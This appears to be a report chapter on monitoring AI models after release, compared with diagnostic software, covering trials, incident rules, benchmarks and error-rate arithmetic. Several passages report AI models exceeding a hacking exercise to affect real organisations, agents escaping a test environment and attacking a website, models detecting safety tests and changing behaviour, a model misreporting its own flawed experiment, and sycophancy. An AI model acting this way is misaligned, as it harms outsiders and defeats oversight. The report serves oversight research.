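*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial of how a chatbot's errors affect doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according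 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These figures include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the other three, so they often resisted the errors.

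Unlike Tsai's ECG trial, this one had no group without advice, so it can't isolate the harm from the wrong advice. All its doctors had taken the course, so it shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but not whether the course helped.

### Which results may not hold for newer models

Goh's trial used GPT-4. GPT-4o was one of three models in Bean's study and the only model used in both Penda studies and the wrong-advice trial. All these models are now well behind the best available. Newer ones have begun to appear in trials. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests prompts meant to make doctors check advice more carefully, and its registry entry lists ChatGPT-5.1.

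The scores of models working alone are the most out of date. The losses in the conversations Bean studied could also shrink if a newer model asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether the people using those models will also do better.

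The wrong-advice result depends less on which model was used, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. It would be hard to show a benefit in the Penda trial with any model, since only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure to prevent.

Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the pace of their trial would take over two years. Penda designed its tool to allow a change of model at any time, so the model tested in such a trial could be obsolete before the results arrived.

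## Monitoring frontier models after release

The company behind a chatbot sees far more of its product in use than the maker of a mammography program does. Questions to ChatGPT or Claude usually pass through servers the company controls, and it can change the model for everyone within hours. But it rarely learns whether an answer was right, because legal advice and travel plans have no equivalent of a cancer registry. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, also does many different jobs, so no single error rate can describe it.

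### What developers publish

With each major model, developers publish a report, often called a system card, on the tests they ran before release. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards, instructions that attackers hide in text the model reads, and findings from METR, a nonprofit that tests models. Outsiders can read the scores but often can't rerun the tests, because developers keep many questions private so that later models don't learn the answers in training.

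The model in a release report may also differ from the product that customers use. OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra compares how often several models cause unintended harm while operating a computer. The tasks were chosen to provoke bad behaviour, much as a test set of mammograms may be enriched with cancers. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI switched off protections that its own products normally have, such as an automatic review of the model's actions. Astra did even better with its default protections on. The comparison may help a buyer choose between models, but it can't be used to predict how often customers will see such behaviour, because they have those protections and mostly set ordinary tasks.

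OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how customers use Claude. An AI model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and drops groups so small that they might identify someone. Staff can then see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. The system could show how many people ask about medicines, but not how many got the wrong dose.

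Companies also limit who gets a model first. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect, but the developer still has to measure the right thing to find the fault.

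When OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in April 2025, none of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model was agreeing with users and praising them too readily. More trial users would not necessarily have helped, since people may well give flattery a good rating.

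### Incident reports and outside tests

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the reports, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

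These laws mainly address catastrophes. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave one voter in ten the wrong registration deadline would fall far below that threshold. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. As with the FDA's database of device reports, nobody will be able to calculate a rate from the counts without knowing how much people used each model.

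One incident in 2026 has an unusually full public record because it happened while a public body was testing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from AISI.

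Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This is not the rate in public use, because AISI gave the model internet access and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. But the two reports let readers compare the developer's explanation with that of the organisation that ran the test. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat such investigations as a third part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use.

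Outside testers can also examine a model once it is on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Testing before release depends largely on the developer's cooperation. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop warn that voluntary arrangements can give governments a skewed picture, because some companies will share more than others (*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, 2024).

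### A gap that a benchmark index did not show

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

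In an earlier round in October, the team gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and a task is ready to automate only at 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch* because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

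Some of the failures would be hard to see in a benchmark score. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported this as a finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. But Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that work.

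The index and the hand-graded scores can both be right. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, while Epoch's staff also have to judge what matters and leave out the rest. An overall score can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering.

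The 17-point gap is still a rough figure. If the November round also had about 11 tasks and each counted equally, going from zero to full marks on one task would raise a model's average by about 9 points. The gap also depends on a single organisation's standard. A larger project, the Remote Labor Index, has human judges compare AI work with a paid professional's on 240 freelance projects. The best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the same update, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, a difference of about five projects that could easily be chance.

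Neither project measures field performance, because the models worked alone and no employee corrected their results. In an office, someone might fix a flawed chart in two minutes, or pass on a false finding because the rest of the report looked competent.

### Whether a test reached the public product

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products answered voters' questions. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that the project had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 contests by late October. In that month's data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled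 a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which other companies' software sends questions to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. McQue (2026) reports both positions for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

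Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A public chatbot is a model plus the company's instructions, search tools and safeguards, and a test of the model alone may leave out the part that would have found the current deadline. The objection matters less if the website did give similar results, but "comparable" could cover a sizeable difference. The tester could settle this by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and having someone grade the answers without knowing which version gave them. Telling an error rate of 33% from one of 25% would take about 500 answers from each version, according to the formula for comparing two periods in the section on approved devices.

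That test would have to happen quickly. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so October's figure may no longer describe the product, and outsiders can no longer test the October version. Election rules also change, so a chatbot whose answers stayed the same would become wrong when a state moved its deadline, just as a diagnostic program would if doctors changed the definition of diabetes.

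Answers about election deadlines are also among the easier ones to grade, because officials publish the correct dates. The two sides can disagree even about this test, and they would have much more to disagree about in a test of whether a chatbot gives good career advice.

### When a model changes without notice

A developer can change a chatbot without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

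Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They argued that GPT-4 had never been able to do the task and had changed only its usual guess. Fewer of the June version's programs ran because it put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers pasted in the whole answer, including the marks. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March one.

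Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. The study is good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, but only weak evidence that it had become less capable. Such a change can still cause trouble. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, most of that code would have failed to run in June, however good it was.

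Developers now commonly offer business customers dated model versions that are supposed to stay the same. This helps, but the rest of the system can still change. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes faults in its computing systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour.

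Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause. The company says its tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. A hospital can have the same trouble with a locked mammography program when someone updates the scanner.

More recent tracking is regular but mostly compares named releases. Epoch has repeated its work tasks on newer models, and the Remote Labor Index adds new models to the same set of projects. Neither would necessarily detect a change within a release. Detecting one requires asking the same product the same questions every week and grading the answers in the same way.

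### How many graded answers a comparison needs

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 1% of answers wrong. A fault like Anthropic's then sends 0.8% of requests to a bad server, where 13.5% of answers are wrong, and the overall error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The table applies the same sample-size formula, significance level and power as before to this and larger changes. It assumes that an expert needs five minutes to grade an answer.

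| Rise in the error rate | Graded answers in each period | Expert time in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | about 2,300 | 190 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | about 7,700 | 640 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | about 163,000 | 13,600 hours |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 | 1,200 hours |

A service that handled a billion questions a day would collect 163,000 answers in about 14 seconds. One expert would need more than seven years of full-time work to grade them, and the comparison needs another 163,000 from the earlier period. A chatbot company lacks people who can identify the wrong answers, while a mammography clinic has to wait years for enough cancers to appear.

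The company would need far fewer answers if it already suspected the bad server. It could compare answers from that server with answers from the others, and fewer than 100 from each would probably be enough to tell 13.5% from 1%. Only the company can make this comparison, because users can't see which server replied.

Some work can be graded automatically. A computer program passes its tests or fails them, although one that passes can still be badly written. For most other work, the obvious way to save labor is to have another AI model do the grading. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. When the true error rate is 1.0%, it marks 2.88% of all answers as wrong, and about two-thirds of those are correct. When the true rate rises to 1.1%, it marks 2.97% as wrong.

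The measured rise is slightly smaller than the real one and noisier, so the comparison now needs about 575,000 answers in each period, which a computer can grade. But if the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong rose from 2.0% to 2.1%, the reported error rate would rise by more than it did for the real decline. This could happen just because the new version of the chatbot wrote longer answers. An expert would still have to check a random sample of the grader's decisions.

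AI graders can be biased as well as noisy. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, ratings by OpenAI's models showed a larger drop in treatment errors than doctors' ratings did.

A developer can also run the old and new versions on the same questions, as researchers have done with mammography software. Suppose that on 0.2% of questions the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and that on 0.1% the reverse is true. The error rate has again risen by 0.1 percentage points, but the comparison needs only about 23,500 questions, because the difficulty of each question is the same for both versions. Outsiders can do this only while the old version is available. The comparison also measures the update's effect only on the stored questions, which may differ from what people will ask next month.

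### Is diagnostic software a fair comparison?

Stein and colleagues say that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, because those effects depend on how people use the model and what other tools it has access to. They argue for learning from medicine, citing the FDA's monitoring of drugs, which links effects across the population to what individual doctors observe and can lead to a new warning or the drug's withdrawal. They also say that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

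They call for governments to connect information on which businesses use a model, what people ask it to do, and what harm follows. The figures they suggest governments ask for include usage by industry and the purpose of requests, such as medical advice or screening job applicants. An incident report alone might record that a chatbot wrongly rejected a job applicant. With usage figures, a regulator could also see whether a few models were screening applicants for most large employers.

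The history of diagnostic software supports monitoring AI models after release more directly than the history of drugs does, because a drug stays chemically the same after approval. ECG programs and sepsis models gave different results as their patients, versions and definitions changed. Chatbots go through similar changes when a new group of users arrives or a developer adds a search tool. People also rely on both kinds of software, and a lawyer who accepts a court case invented by a chatbot makes much the same mistake as a doctor who accepts an ECG program's false report of atrial fibrillation.

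The comparison is weaker where nobody can define a right answer. A woman either has breast cancer or does not, even if doctors need a year to find out, but two good editors may disagree about whether a summary is accurate enough. Context can also decide whether an answer is harmful. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email that might be marketing or an attempt at fraud. The model that writes it often has no information about how it will be used, and neither would a grader who saw only the text.

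That limits how much of a chatbot's work anyone can monitor in the way a registry monitors mammograms, but the method can still be used for work that people can check, such as answers about election deadlines and drug doses, or computer code. For open-ended work, the Remote Labor Index uses a professional's finished project as its standard. This is similar to having panels of cardiologists grade ECG programs, and it will lead to some of the same disagreements.

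AI companies can watch usage centrally and correct a fault quickly, so another objection is that they have less need of registries and long studies. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model after three days, while American radiologists used CAD for nine years before the first large study of cancer outcomes appeared. Speed is an advantage when the fault is obvious, but it did not help Anthropic much in August 2025, when engineers first had to work out what was wrong.

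Companies can also miss what their own systems record. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The allegations concern internal testing, where OpenAI had removed protections that its public products have, but a company's own experiments should be easier to monitor than the use of its products by millions of customers.

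The information needed to monitor a model is also sometimes split between companies. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo, whose language-learning app uses an OpenAI model. Duolingo knows what its learners are trying to do, while OpenAI runs the model and may have promised not to look closely at the requests. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own machines, and there may be nobody who can collect usage data.

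Companies increasingly rely on one AI model to monitor another during customers' long automated tasks. The monitoring model reads the other model's actions and written reasoning, and can stop it before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. It also finds that models often suspect they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour with customers.

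Mammography software can't detect that it is being tested, but radiologists know when they are in an experiment, and they have read mammograms differently in experiments than in clinics. Researchers avoided this problem by following what happened to patients after routine screening. To do a comparable study of a chatbot, researchers would take a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent, and ask each user some weeks later what they did with the answer and how it turned out.
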